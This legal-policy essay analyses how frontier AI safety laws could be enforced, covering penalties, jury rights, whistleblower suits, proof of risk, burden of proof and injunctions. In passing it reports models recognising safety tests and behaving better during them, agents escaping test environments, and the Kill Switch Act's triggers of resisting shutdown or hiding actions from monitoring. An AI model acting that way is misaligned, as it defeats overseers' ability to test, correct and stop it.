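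A second enforcer makes such arrangements harder and raises the chance that someone will act. If a single enforcer catches only 40 percent of violations, a $1 billion penalty costs the developer $400 million on average, which is less than the $600 million safeguard. If a second, independent authority also catches 40 percent, the chance that at least one of them acts is 64 percent. The average penalty rises to $640 million, even if the developer pays only once, so installing the safeguard becomes cheaper than skipping it. The real gain would be smaller, because both authorities would probably rely on the same reports.

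In the EU, only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and it does so mostly through its AI Office. Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a systemic risk, which partly compensates for the office's shortage of experts. But a private citizen cannot make the office act. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it may hesitate to fine an American developer during a trade dispute.

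### Why a federal agency may need a jury

Congress has often let federal agencies impose fines themselves, which is usually faster than suing. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court restricted this practice. The SEC had used an in-house procedure, without a jury, to impose a civil penalty for securities fraud. The Court held that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of suits that common-law courts traditionally heard.

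The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The remedy mattered most, because civil penalties punish wrongdoing instead of restoring what someone lost, which makes them a traditional legal remedy. Securities fraud also closely resembles the older common-law claim of fraud. The Court has long recognized an exception for "public rights", which covers subjects such as immigration and tax collection. It had earlier applied the exception to some statutory standards that resembled no common-law claim, but it refused to extend it to fraud.

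How the law defines an AI violation could therefore determine whether an agency can impose a fine without going to court. A fine for failing to report an incident does not clearly resemble any common-law claim, so an agency might be able to impose it without a jury. But a fine for creating an unreasonable risk uses the standard from negligence, which is a common-law claim, so a developer would have a strong argument that it is entitled to a jury trial.

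On 4 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could assess penalties without a jury, because its orders do not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC had assessed penalties of roughly $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon after finding that the two mobile phone companies failed to take reasonable steps to keep customers' location data confidential.

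A company that receives such an order can ignore it. The FCC can then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which has five years to sue. The Department must prove the whole case again, before a jury if either side wants one. In the meantime, the company owes no interest, and the FCC cannot use the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties immediately by garnishing wages.

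An AI agency could work the same way. Its specialists would investigate a developer, hear its side and propose a penalty, and a jury would make the final decision on the facts. The Congressional Research Service suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a trial. It also notes that the Justice Department might decline a case because of limited resources or different priorities, and that Congress could avoid this by letting an agency sue on its own. Delay is a particular problem with AI because a developer may have replaced its model several times within five years.

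The FRONTIER Act avoids the jury problem by sending penalty claims to court from the start. But the Commerce Department would have the expertise, since it would write the rules and receive the reports, while the US attorney general, whom the president can fire at will, would bring the federal cases. A verifier that found a violation of the rules on independent verification could refer it directly to the attorney general, so Commerce could not suppress the finding.

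### Paying insiders to sue for the government

Whistleblowers usually report a violation and leave the authorities to act. A *qui tam* law lets them sue in the government's name and keep part of any money recovered. Under the best-known example, the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government generally receives between 15 and 30 percent of what it recovers. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that such a person needs no injury of her own, because the government has in effect assigned her part of its claim.

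Under such a law, a researcher who knew why her employer chose the 90 percent limit could file a case even if officials had never heard of it. Neither SB 53 nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act allows this, and it would work only with large penalties. A 15 percent share of a $1 billion penalty is $150 million, but the same share of SB 53's $1 million maximum is $150,000, which may not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk her career.

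The reward can also encourage insiders to delay reporting. If a penalty grows by $1 million for every day that a violation continues, an insider who expects 15 percent of the penalty gains $150,000 a day by staying silent. Waiting 100 days would add $15 million to her reward while the public remained in danger. A legislature could reduce her share if she delayed.

Another danger is that people will bring too many weak suits. California has let workers sue employers for state labour-law penalties since 2004, but it narrowed the law in 2024 after years of complaints from businesses about excessive litigation. Letting the attorney general screen suits, and take over or dismiss bad ones, would help. A federal law would also raise a constitutional doubt that a state law would avoid. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in a 2023 dissent that *qui tam* suits may take power that belongs to the executive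 branch.

### Whether states will keep their power to enforce

Under the July text of the U.S. House bill, a state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to the Commerce Department. States that opted in could also see verifiers' reports on the largest companies and sue for federal penalties and injunctions. A developer might argue that a state enforcing federal law needs an injury of its own, but courts have sometimes accepted a state's interest in protecting its residents.

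The federal government would still have priority over the states. A state would have to notify the US attorney general of its case, normally before filing, and the attorney general could intervene. If the attorney general sued first over the same violation, the state could not sue while the federal case continued. If the state sued first, a federal suit would stop the state's case, which could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

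A federal attorney general could use these rules to protect a developer, as South Carolina tried to protect Laidlaw, by suing it and settling for a small sum. The settlement would probably end the state's case too. The bill has no exception for federal cases that the government fails to pursue diligently. Adding one would preserve much of the value of having a second enforcer.

In return for this limited role, states would lose the power to enforce most of their own frontier safety rules, but they would keep general laws that do not target AI developers. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, released a summary of a version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She had not published the bill text by late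 November, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

Her version would be much better for state enforcers, though it could cause arguments about which law is more protective. California's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than the federal bill's 72 hours, but a state might have stronger rules on another part of the same subject. A developer sued by a state could spend months disputing the comparison before the court considered what the company had done.

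President Donald Trump has also tried to restrain the states without new legislation. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers onerous. The next day, the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides it. Unless a court agrees, California's attorney general can keep enforcing SB 53, but a state that relies more on federal money may decide not to pass a similar law.

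## Proving unreasonable risk when nothing has gone wrong

An attorney general who sues before any accident has to prove the danger without the evidence an accident would provide. Suppose a state has banned unreasonable risk outright, and its attorney general wants to penalize the developer with the 90 percent limit. He has to convince a court that releasing the model without the $600 million safeguard put people at risk. He also needs some idea of how large the risk was, because otherwise the court can't decide whether a careful developer would have paid to reduce it.

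Whether a risk exists, how large it is and whether it is reasonable are separate questions, and evidence that settles one may be of little use in answering the others. A test can show that the model is able to break into a power company's network, but not how often anyone will try. Similarly, an invoice for the safeguard is evidence of its cost, but other evidence is needed to establish whether the public needed it.

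### How sure the court must be

In American civil cases, including most suits for civil penalties, the party that sues must usually show that its claims are more likely true than not. In criminal cases, the prosecution must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Both standards set how sure the court must be, but they don't set a minimum level of risk.

A developer cannot defeat a claim of unreasonable risk just by showing that a catastrophe was unlikely. Suppose a company dumps a chemical into a reservoir, and inspectors shut off the water before anyone drinks it. Laboratory evidence persuades the court that there is a 70 percent chance the chemical was a poison that would have killed one in every thousand people who drank the water. The court can then find it more likely than not that the company created a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for each customer, without finding that any particular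 customer would probably have died.

The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate for frontier models, because there is no record of catastrophes to count. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand is describing partly the model and partly her own ignorance. A court could deal with this by first ruling on ordinary facts, such as whether the model could break into the grid's control systems, whether users could easily defeat its safeguards, and what the company's staff knew. It would then ask how much risk a careful developer would have seen in those facts.

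### Risk without injury in British workplace law

British prosecutors have brought cases over risk alone for decades. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses without exposing people outside their workforce to health or safety risks, as far as is reasonably practicable. A breach is a crime, so prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof than an American attorney general seeking a civil penalty.

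In the Science Museum case (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers on a museum building. Nobody had fallen ill, and the museum's trustees argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. They lost their appeal. Lord Justice Steyn held that "risk" has its ordinary meaning, the possibility of danger, and that a narrower reading would make the Act much harder to enforce. On that reasoning, a badly isolated test environment creates a risk before any agent escapes from it.

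*Chargot* (2008) concerned a worker who died when his dumper truck overturned and buried him in its load. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the prosecution had to prove that the employer had exposed the worker to a risk, but did not have to identify what the employer had done wrong. The law firm CMS's *R v Chargot* explains that the accident itself could be evidence of that exposure. Under section 40 of the Act, the employer then had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

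An enforcer who acts before any accident can't take this shortcut. Lord Hope, who gave the leading speech in *Chargot*, said that when a risk has not led to injury, the prosecutor must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer failed in its duty. An attorney general would therefore have to describe a specific danger, such as an unskilled hacker using the model to black out a city, and show what the developer did or failed to do that exposed people to it.

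The risk need not be large. In 2006 a nine-year-old boy reached through a 16-centimetre gap beside the electric gates of a new block of flats and pressed the exit button. The gates crushed him as they opened. The trial judge dismissed a charge against the firm that had fitted the electrical parts, partly because he thought the risk was not foreseeable. The Court of Appeal revived the charge in *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), holding that the prosecution only had to prove a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful. The prosecution did not have to prove that the firm's work caused the death, or that a reasonable company would have noticed the danger.

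In 2011, the same court partly restored foreseeability when it decided two appeals by the companies Tangerine and Veolia. According to Local Government Lawyer, it held that whether someone could have foreseen the danger is part of deciding whether a material risk existed. The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* notes that the court also confirmed companies can commit these offences when nobody has been injured.

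Foreseeability would matter at least as much in America, where SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material". A developer could argue that nobody expected its model to acquire a dangerous new ability, but that argument would be weak if the developer's own researchers had been testing for that ability. Neither text defines "material", so an American court might also require a larger risk than the British threshold.

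British law considers the size of the risk mainly when deciding what was reasonably practicable. According to *Proving the offence*, a guide by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, a company must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. It can leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than ordinary negligence, because a company may have to take a precaution even if the burden is somewhat greater than the harm prevented.

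### What American courts have required

American courts have faced similar uncertainty about pollution and toxic chemicals. In the 1970s, two federal appeals courts allowed the government to act on incomplete evidence. Later courts demanded more evidence, but they were applying differently worded statutes.

In *Reserve Mining* (1975), a company was dumping about 67,000 tons of mining waste a day into Lake Superior, the source of drinking water for Duluth, Minnesota, and other towns. The waste contained fibres similar to asbestos. Scientists knew that inhaling asbestos could cause cancer, but not whether swallowing these fibres could. The court did not find it more likely than not that the water would harm anyone, but it held that the company was endangering public health because the evidence justified a reasonable medical concern. It required the company to stop, but gave it time to move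 its waste disposal onto land.

In *Ethyl* (1976), a manufacturer of lead additives challenged an order by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reduce the lead in petrol. The law let the EPA regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the manufacturer argued that this required proof of actual harm. A closely divided court disagreed, reasoning that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a lower probability is enough when the harm would be worse. This principle helps a government worried about AI catastrophes, which would be extremely severe even if improbable.

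The Supreme Court was more demanding in the *Benzene* case (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene, a cause of leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to one. It relied largely on an assumption that no level of a carcinogen is safe. The Court struck down the new limit, but no opinion had a majority. In the main opinion, four justices required the agency to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. They suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would not be significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. They also allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions if reputable science supported them.

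The government's evidence failed for a different reason in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991). The EPA had banned most products containing asbestos under a law that applied to an "unreasonable risk", a phrase California later used in SB 1047. Asbestos was plainly dangerous, but the court overturned most of the ban because the EPA had not properly considered less burdensome measures or justified the cost of banning each product. By the EPA's own estimates, some of the bans would have cost $200–300 million and saved about seven lives. In 2016 Congress changed the law so that the EPA must ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, but consider them when choosing how to restrict it.

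A legislature's choice of words therefore affects what the state has to prove. To show that a developer "endangered" the public, the state might need only credible evidence of a serious possibility of harm. To show that the developer created an "unreasonable" risk, it would probably also need evidence about safeguards and their costs. Lawmakers could follow the 2016 amendment and make costs relevant only to the remedy, but then a developer could break the law even if it had taken every worthwhile precaution.

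Three of these four cases also involved general agency rules, and courts usually give some weight to an agency's scientific judgment when they review such rules. In a penalty suit against one developer, the judge or jury would have to find the facts itself. An attorney general could cite *Ethyl* for its definition of danger but would not get the deference that the court gave the EPA.

### Capability tests

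Tests of what a model can do are often the best evidence that a risk exists. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a power company's network, the test proves that it can. If the model fails, that is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given poor instructions or too little time, and a more patient hacker might succeed with it. Test results therefore usually help the state prove a risk more than they help the developer disprove one.

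A model that recognizes a safety test may also behave better during it than it would for a customer. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Good behavior in testing is therefore weaker evidence that a developer's model is safe. A high hacking score is harder to dispute on these grounds, because a model cannot fake an ability it does not have.

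Test results also go out of date quickly. Ramakrishnan cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which reports that performance on a leading coding test rose from 60 percent of the human level to nearly 100 percent in one year. Once almost every model passes, a test no longer helps a court tell an unusually dangerous model from an ordinary one. A developer that relied on a year-old result for an earlier model would have to explain why it still applied.

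The developer with the 90 percent limit might respond that its 85 percent score exaggerates the danger. Test networks often have no security staff watching them, and the model may have seen the answers during training. Suppose that 20 of 100 models like this one could really attack a power grid, and that the test gives a high score to 90 percent of the dangerous models and 30 percent of the harmless ones. Then 18 dangerous models and 24 harmless ones get high scores, so a model with a high score has a 43 percent chance of being dangerous, which is less than "more likely than not". If the model also gets a high score on a second, independent test of the same quality, the chance rises to 69 percent. A second test with the same flaws as the first would add much less.

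A developer that advertises its model's abilities to customers will struggle to persuade a court that its tests overstate them. Ramakrishnan, for example, quotes Anthropic's April 2026 claim that one of its models had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and web browser".

Even if a model is clearly capable of an attack, the developer can argue that hackers already had other tools. The U.S. House of Representatives bill allows one version of this argument, because it excludes from catastrophic risk any information from a model that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. The state could answer with an experiment comparing people who use the model with people who have only the internet. If 30 percent of the people with the model can complete a simulated attack, compared with 10 percent of those without it, the model has made a real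 difference.

### Near misses and the company's own records

Near misses can reveal more about the size of a risk because they happen in real operations. In *Smith v Gatwick Airport Ltd* (2003), a fire door came off its magnetic catch as an airport buggy drove past. A passenger put out her hand, and a protruding screw stripped the skin from her finger. Nobody could say why the catch had failed, and the trial judge dismissed the charge. The High Court disagreed, because a faulty door with a screw sticking out was enough evidence of a risk to require an answer from the defendant.

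The airport's records also included four earlier fault reports. Both sides accepted that these were relevant to whether the airport could reasonably have done more, but the airport said some might have concerned other doors. A developer could similarly argue that its earlier incidents involved a different model or test environment. It might add that the incidents show its safeguards work, since none of them hurt anyone. An incident is evidence of care if a barrier stopped the agent, but not if the developer was just lucky, for example because a bug happened to disable an escaped worm.

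A long record without disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Suppose a company loses control of agents 80 times without serious harm. If each incident had a 3.7 percent chance of ending in disaster, the company would have about a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding disaster all 80 times. The record therefore makes a risk much higher than 3.7 percent per incident implausible, but it can't rule out a risk of 2 or 3 percent, which would be alarming if the disaster could kill thousands of people.

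Breaking its own framework is stronger evidence against a developer. If a company promised to install a safeguard when a model reached a certain score, it must have thought the safeguard was feasible and probably thought it was worth the cost. British law gives a similar role to official codes of practice. The HSE guide explains that once prosecutors prove that a company departed from a relevant approved code, the court will treat this as proof of a violation unless the company shows that it met its duty in another way. A developer's framework deserves less weight, because no regulator approved it and the company may have promised more than the law requires. In any case, the developer with the 90 percent limit kept its promise, so the state would have to look elsewhere. (Whether keeping the promise should protect it is a matter for compliance defenses.)

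A researcher's written warning that 90 percent was too high would help show that the danger was foreseeable. The developer could reply that its staff disagree all the time and that managers cannot act on every warning. That reply is reasonable if the managers investigated this warning and gave a reason for rejecting it. It is much less convincing if the only recorded reason was the $600 million.

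Using such records in court has a drawback. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks they understand poorly. A court can weaken the incentive not to look by treating a failure to do ordinary testing as evidence of carelessness. Kierans and colleagues also cite nuclear industry interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can significantly reduce a company's exposure to liability.

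### What other developers do

If three competitors use a limit of 50 percent, the state can argue that a stricter limit is practical and affordable. The developer may answer that its model is different, perhaps because only approved customers can use it. If true, this is a good answer because hackers have fewer opportunities when a model has fewer users.

The comparison can also help the developer if everyone uses 90 percent. But American courts do not treat common practice as conclusive. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly lacked one. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost without it. In the British gate case, evidence that installers commonly put the button in the same place also did not get the charge dismissed. The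 judges observed that the practice might not extend to gates with a gap large enough for a child to lean through.

Published standards may give courts some guidance when the whole industry is lax. Kierans and colleagues argue that a voluntary standard, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can influence what a court considers reasonable. A developer could object that such standards are too general to settle whether its limit should have been 50 or 90 percent.

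### When experts disagree tenfold

Suppose the court accepts that a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm. The state's expert testifies that the safeguard would have reduced its probability by 1 percentage point, and the developer's expert says 0.1 points. The safeguard would have prevented $1 billion of expected harm by the state's estimate and $100 million by the developer's. Whether this disagreement matters depends on the price of the safeguard.

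| Cost of the safeguard | State's estimate: prevents $1 billion | Developer's estimate: prevents $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Install | Install |
| $600 million | Install | Skip |
| $1.5 billion | Skip | Skip |

The court has to choose between the experts only if the safeguard costs between $100 million and $1 billion. If the experts also disagreed tenfold about the harm, and the developer's expert put it at $10 billion, that range would widen to between $10 million and $1 billion.

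The $600 million safeguard falls within the disputed range. A careful developer would weigh both experts' estimates rather than adopt the one more likely to be right. If it thought each equally likely to be right, it would expect the safeguard to prevent $550 million of harm on average, slightly less than its cost. It would install the safeguard only if it gave the state's expert more than about a 56 percent chance of being right.

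The difference between the approaches can be much larger. Suppose the estimates are 3 points and 0.3 points, and the court thinks the state's expert has only a 30 percent chance of being right. If the court adopts the more credible number, the safeguard prevents $300 million of harm and the developer wins. If it weighs both, the safeguard prevents $1.11 billion on average, nearly twice what it costs. A careful developer would not ignore a 30 percent chance of such a large danger. The court should therefore ask whether, given all the evidence, it is more likely than not that a careful developer would have installed the safeguard. It does not have to decide first which expert is right.

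The British test would change the result in the evenly balanced case. The developer would have to install the $600 million safeguard, because a cost only 9 percent above the $550 million of harm it would prevent is hardly grossly disproportionate. By the developer's estimate, however, the safeguard costs six times the harm it would prevent, and a court might well excuse the developer.

A U.S. federal judge must exclude expert testimony that lacks a reliable basis, so an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent without supporting the number may not be allowed to testify. The state would do better to call several witnesses on narrower points, such as how often the model completes an attack, how many hackers have access to it, and how long a power company would take to recover. The jury would still have to combine their answers, but it would know where the numbers came from.

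### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. In an American civil penalty case, that party is normally the state. In Britain, once prosecutors have proved that a risk existed, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. It only has to show that this is more likely than not, even though the case is criminal.

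British courts have accepted this arrangement for workplace safety, but not everywhere. The HSE guide cites a 2002 ruling that the burden on employers is justified, necessary and proportionate, but a 2007 ruling on official secrets required defendants only to produce some evidence, which the prosecution then had to disprove. *Don't mention rights* (2008), a legal blog post, quotes Lord Hope explaining in *Chargot* that there is no rule of thumb for deciding when such a burden is fair. A court has to examine the particular law and how it applies to the case.

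The best argument for shifting the burden of proof to AI developers is that they already have the evidence, including which safeguards they considered and why they rejected them. The shift would also remove much of the benefit of not knowing the risks, since a company that ran no tests would have little evidence to defend itself with.

Courts could penalize developers whose models are safe but who cannot prove it. Suppose a law required a developer to show, with 95 percent confidence, that each release had less than a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the only evidence were past releases of similar models, the developer would need about 3,000 of them without a catastrophe. No company could meet that requirement. A small developer might also lose because it could not afford as many experts as a rich one.

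Polinsky and Shavell's formula for legal mistakes gives the effect on deterrence. Suppose courts clear 50 percent of careless developers and wrongly penalize 5 percent of careful ones when the state bears the burden of proof, but clear 10 percent and wrongly penalize 30 percent when the company bears it. If detection is certain, a $1.2 billion penalty deters violations that save up to $540 million under the first rule and $720 million under the second. The developer would therefore install the $600 million safeguard only under the second rule. But if 80 of every 100 releases were careful, courts would wrongly penalize 24 of them under that rule, compared with four under the first.

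The British version is less severe than a duty to prove that a model is safe, because the prosecution must first prove the danger. The company then has to justify only the precautions it left out. HSE still advises prosecutors to present their own evidence of what the company could have done, because they may lose the chance to do so later. An AI statute could likewise require the state to prove a specific risk and identify an available safeguard before the developer has to justify leaving it out.

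The FRONTIER Act keeps the burden of proof on the government. Even for an emergency order, the Commerce Department would have to show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supported its decision. The bill does not specify how much evidence is adequate.

For penalties, a milder shift is probably better than the full British rule. Once the state had identified a risk and a safeguard, the developer would have to explain why it omitted the safeguard and produce the supporting records, but the state would still have to persuade the court that the omission was unreasonable. If the developer with the 90 percent limit could offer no explanation, the court could infer that it had no good reason. If it produced a serious analysis that put the benefit of the safeguard at $100 million, the state would have to show why a careful developer would not have relied on that analysis.

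## Stopping training or deployment by order

Suppose a court agrees that the developer with the 90 percent limit took an unreasonable risk. A penalty punishes the company for releasing its model without the $600 million safeguard, but customers can still use the model afterward. To remove the danger, someone has to order the company to change what it is doing.

The government can ask a court for an injunction. A legislature can also let an official issue an emergency order first and defend it before a judge later. Or the law can bar a company from releasing a model, or require the company to withdraw it, until it meets some condition. These routes differ mainly in how much the government has to prove, and to whom, before training or deployment stops.

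### What a court requires before it orders a halt

Lawsuits can take years, so it often matters most whether the court will stop the activity while the case continues. An order of this kind is a preliminary injunction. The usual federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it might injure whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that whoever asks for a preliminary injunction must show that:

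- they are likely to win the case
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later payment could not make good
- the balance of hardships favours them
- the order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, the Supreme Court held that the lower courts had been too lenient in accepting a possibility of irreparable harm, and that the harm must be likely. This is a serious obstacle for a government worried about catastrophes. Read literally, the test would never allow a preliminary injunction against a 2 percent chance of mass death, however many people might die. The government's best answer is that the harm is the public's exposure to an illegal risk, which is already happening and which no later payment can undo. The *Ethyl* decision on leaded petrol supports this argument, because the court judged danger by both its probability and its severity. But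 that court was interpreting a pollution statute, and a judge applying *Winter* would not have to follow it.

California makes it easier for governments to get injunctions. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to stop a company from taking kinds of hazardous waste that the county said the company's land-use permit did not cover. The state supreme court held that when a law expressly provides for injunctions and the government will probably win, judges should presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant. If the defendant rebuts this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, the judge weighs the actual harm to each side.

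A developer facing the loss of its main product could probably show grave harm, so the presumption would help the state most when it asks for something narrow, such as turning off one function. The presumption also depends on the legislature having mentioned injunctions. The vetoed SB 1047 mentioned them, but the enforcement section of California's current law, SB 53, provides only for civil penalties.

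Some federal judges also used to make it easier for agencies to get temporary orders, but the Supreme Court ended most of this in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024). The National Labor Relations Board wanted Starbucks to rehire workers it had fired from a Memphis café during a union campaign. The statute let courts grant temporary relief that was "just and proper", and some courts had required little more than reasonable cause to believe that the employer had broken the law. The Supreme Court held that judges must apply the four *Winter* requirements unless Congress clearly tells them not to.

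The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, requires the court to issue an injunction without any showing of irreparable harm if a company has violated an emergency order or is about to. For other violations, such as refusing to hire a verifier, the government could ask for an injunction "ensuring compliance", but the bill does not relax the test, so *Winter* would probably apply. A judge may doubt that a missing verifier is likely to cause irreparable harm before trial. The easier test would therefore apply only after an official had found an emergency.

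### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

Courts have already heard claims that an experiment could destroy the world. In 2008, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at very high energies. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American involvement in the project until more safety work was done. They feared that a collision might produce a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth, or a hypothetical form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself.

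The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction costs and did not control the project, so the environmental law the plaintiffs relied on did not apply. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal because it found Wagner's fear too speculative to give him standing. Neither court decided whether the collider was safe.

The European Court of Human Rights also refused an urgent request in August 2008, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint in 2010. The German judges reasoned that the complainant had to explain how the experiment could conceivably cause the alleged harm, even if that harm was the destruction of the Earth, and that general distrust of physics was not enough.

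Without some requirement like this, a plaintiff could stop almost any experiment by imagining a large enough disaster. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people alive today is an expected loss of less than a hundredth of a life. But if the plaintiff adds ten thousand trillion people who might live in the future, the same chance becomes an expected loss of 10,000 lives, which would outweigh the benefits of most experiments. The court's decision would then depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure.

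The law professor Eric Johnson thought courts could do better than avoid the question. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he explained that a judge would struggle because the physics is too hard for outsiders to check, most of the experts have a professional interest in the experiment, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when the possible loss is everything. He suggested that a judge could examine the people and institutions behind the assurances of safety, including whether they have had to replace their theory, whether their work has contained mistakes, and whether loyalty or career interests could have biased them. Johnson noted that physicists had changed their case for the collider's safety, first expecting it to make no black holes and later arguing that any black holes would evaporate.

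A judge could ask similar questions about the model with the 90 percent limit. Perhaps the company first claimed that the model could not attack a power grid, then that its safeguards would prevent an attack, and finally that hackers had other tools anyway. Shifting arguments are a reason to trust the latest one less, though they don't prove that the model is dangerous, since new evidence can justify a new argument. Suppose the company's analysis puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but analyses of this quality are badly wrong 1 percent of the time, and in those cases the chance is 5 percent. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, or 500 times the company's figure.

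The collider's defenders could also point out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies with at least as much energy for billions of years, so the experiment had in effect already happened many times. AI developers have no comparable evidence for a new model. But some of the dangers of AI are much less speculative than a black hole. A state that can describe how an agent left its test environment and broke into another company's servers has explained how harm could happen, as the German court demanded. If the state's only evidence is a theory that some future model will deceive everyone and seize power, its case looks more like Wagner's, at least until tests reveal such behavior.

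### Why an order to be reasonable can fail

A government that wins its case still has to write an order the company can follow. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, failed to do this in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). An employee at LabMD, a small medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information about some 9,300 people. The FTC ordered the company to create and maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

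A federal appeals court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had broken the law, but it refused to enforce the FTC's order. The order told the company to overhaul its security, but left the details open and didn't prohibit any particular act. The judges imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of contempt for leaving out some safeguard. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable program needed the safeguard, LabMD's expert would disagree, and the order would give the judge no way to choose between them. If the judge then added the safeguard to the order, the same dispute would arise over the next one, until the court was running the company's security program.

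The same thing would happen if a court simply ordered a developer to "take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic risk". The company could install a cheap filter, call it reasonable and wait for the state to prove otherwise. So a legislature can define the violation as unreasonable risk, because the court hears evidence before deciding whether there was one, but the order at the end of the case has to be much more precise. For the developer with the 90 percent limit, it might look like this:

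1. **Models covered.** The released model, any version the company makes by modifying it, and any new model it trains mainly on the first one's outputs.
2. **What the company must stop.** Providing these models to anyone outside the company, or running them internally with internet access, unless the named safeguard is on.
3. **What it may still do.** Run the models in an isolated environment to test and repair them. Hospitals and utilities that already depend on the model have 14 days to move to an earlier one.
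4. **How the order ends.** A team approved by the court makes 300 attempts, using methods set out in an annex, to get the model to attack a copy of a power company's network. The restrictions end if every attempt fails.
5. **Records.** The company keeps the weights and logs, and each week it gives the court's expert a list of its large computing jobs.
6. **Expiry.** The order lapses after 90 days unless the state produces fresh evidence.

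The number of attempts matters because a model can pass a short test by luck. A model that still helped with 1 percent of attempts would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 attempts without helping, but a 61 percent chance of getting through 50. Even a perfect score would not prove that the model is safe against a hacker who tries 10,000 times, so the court should choose the number with real attackers in mind.

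A precise order can also fall short, because the company could install the named safeguard and leave a different weakness that nobody had noticed when the judge signed the order. Either side should be able to ask the judge to revise it, and the state should expect to do so often, because both the models and the methods of attacking them change quickly.

### Homeland Security and the AI Kill Switch Act

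Several American proposals would create a special power to stop frontier models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced one of them, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system once a "covered incident has occurred". The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

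A covered incident does not have to hurt anyone. A system would only have to interfere with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hide an ability or action from monitoring, or pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage also counts. This threshold is low, since software often pursues unintended goals, though the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. But the incident would have to happen first, so the Secretary could not act on a warning alone. If the developer with the 90 percent limit had released a dangerous model, Homeland Security could not issue an order until the model misbehaved.

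The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill itself would let the Secretary issue orders only after an incident. The bill would also require companies to be able to shut a system down or cut off its users. Officials writing the rules would have to consider requiring gentler measures as well, such as slowing the system or moving users to an earlier version, for use when evidence points to a credible risk of an incident.

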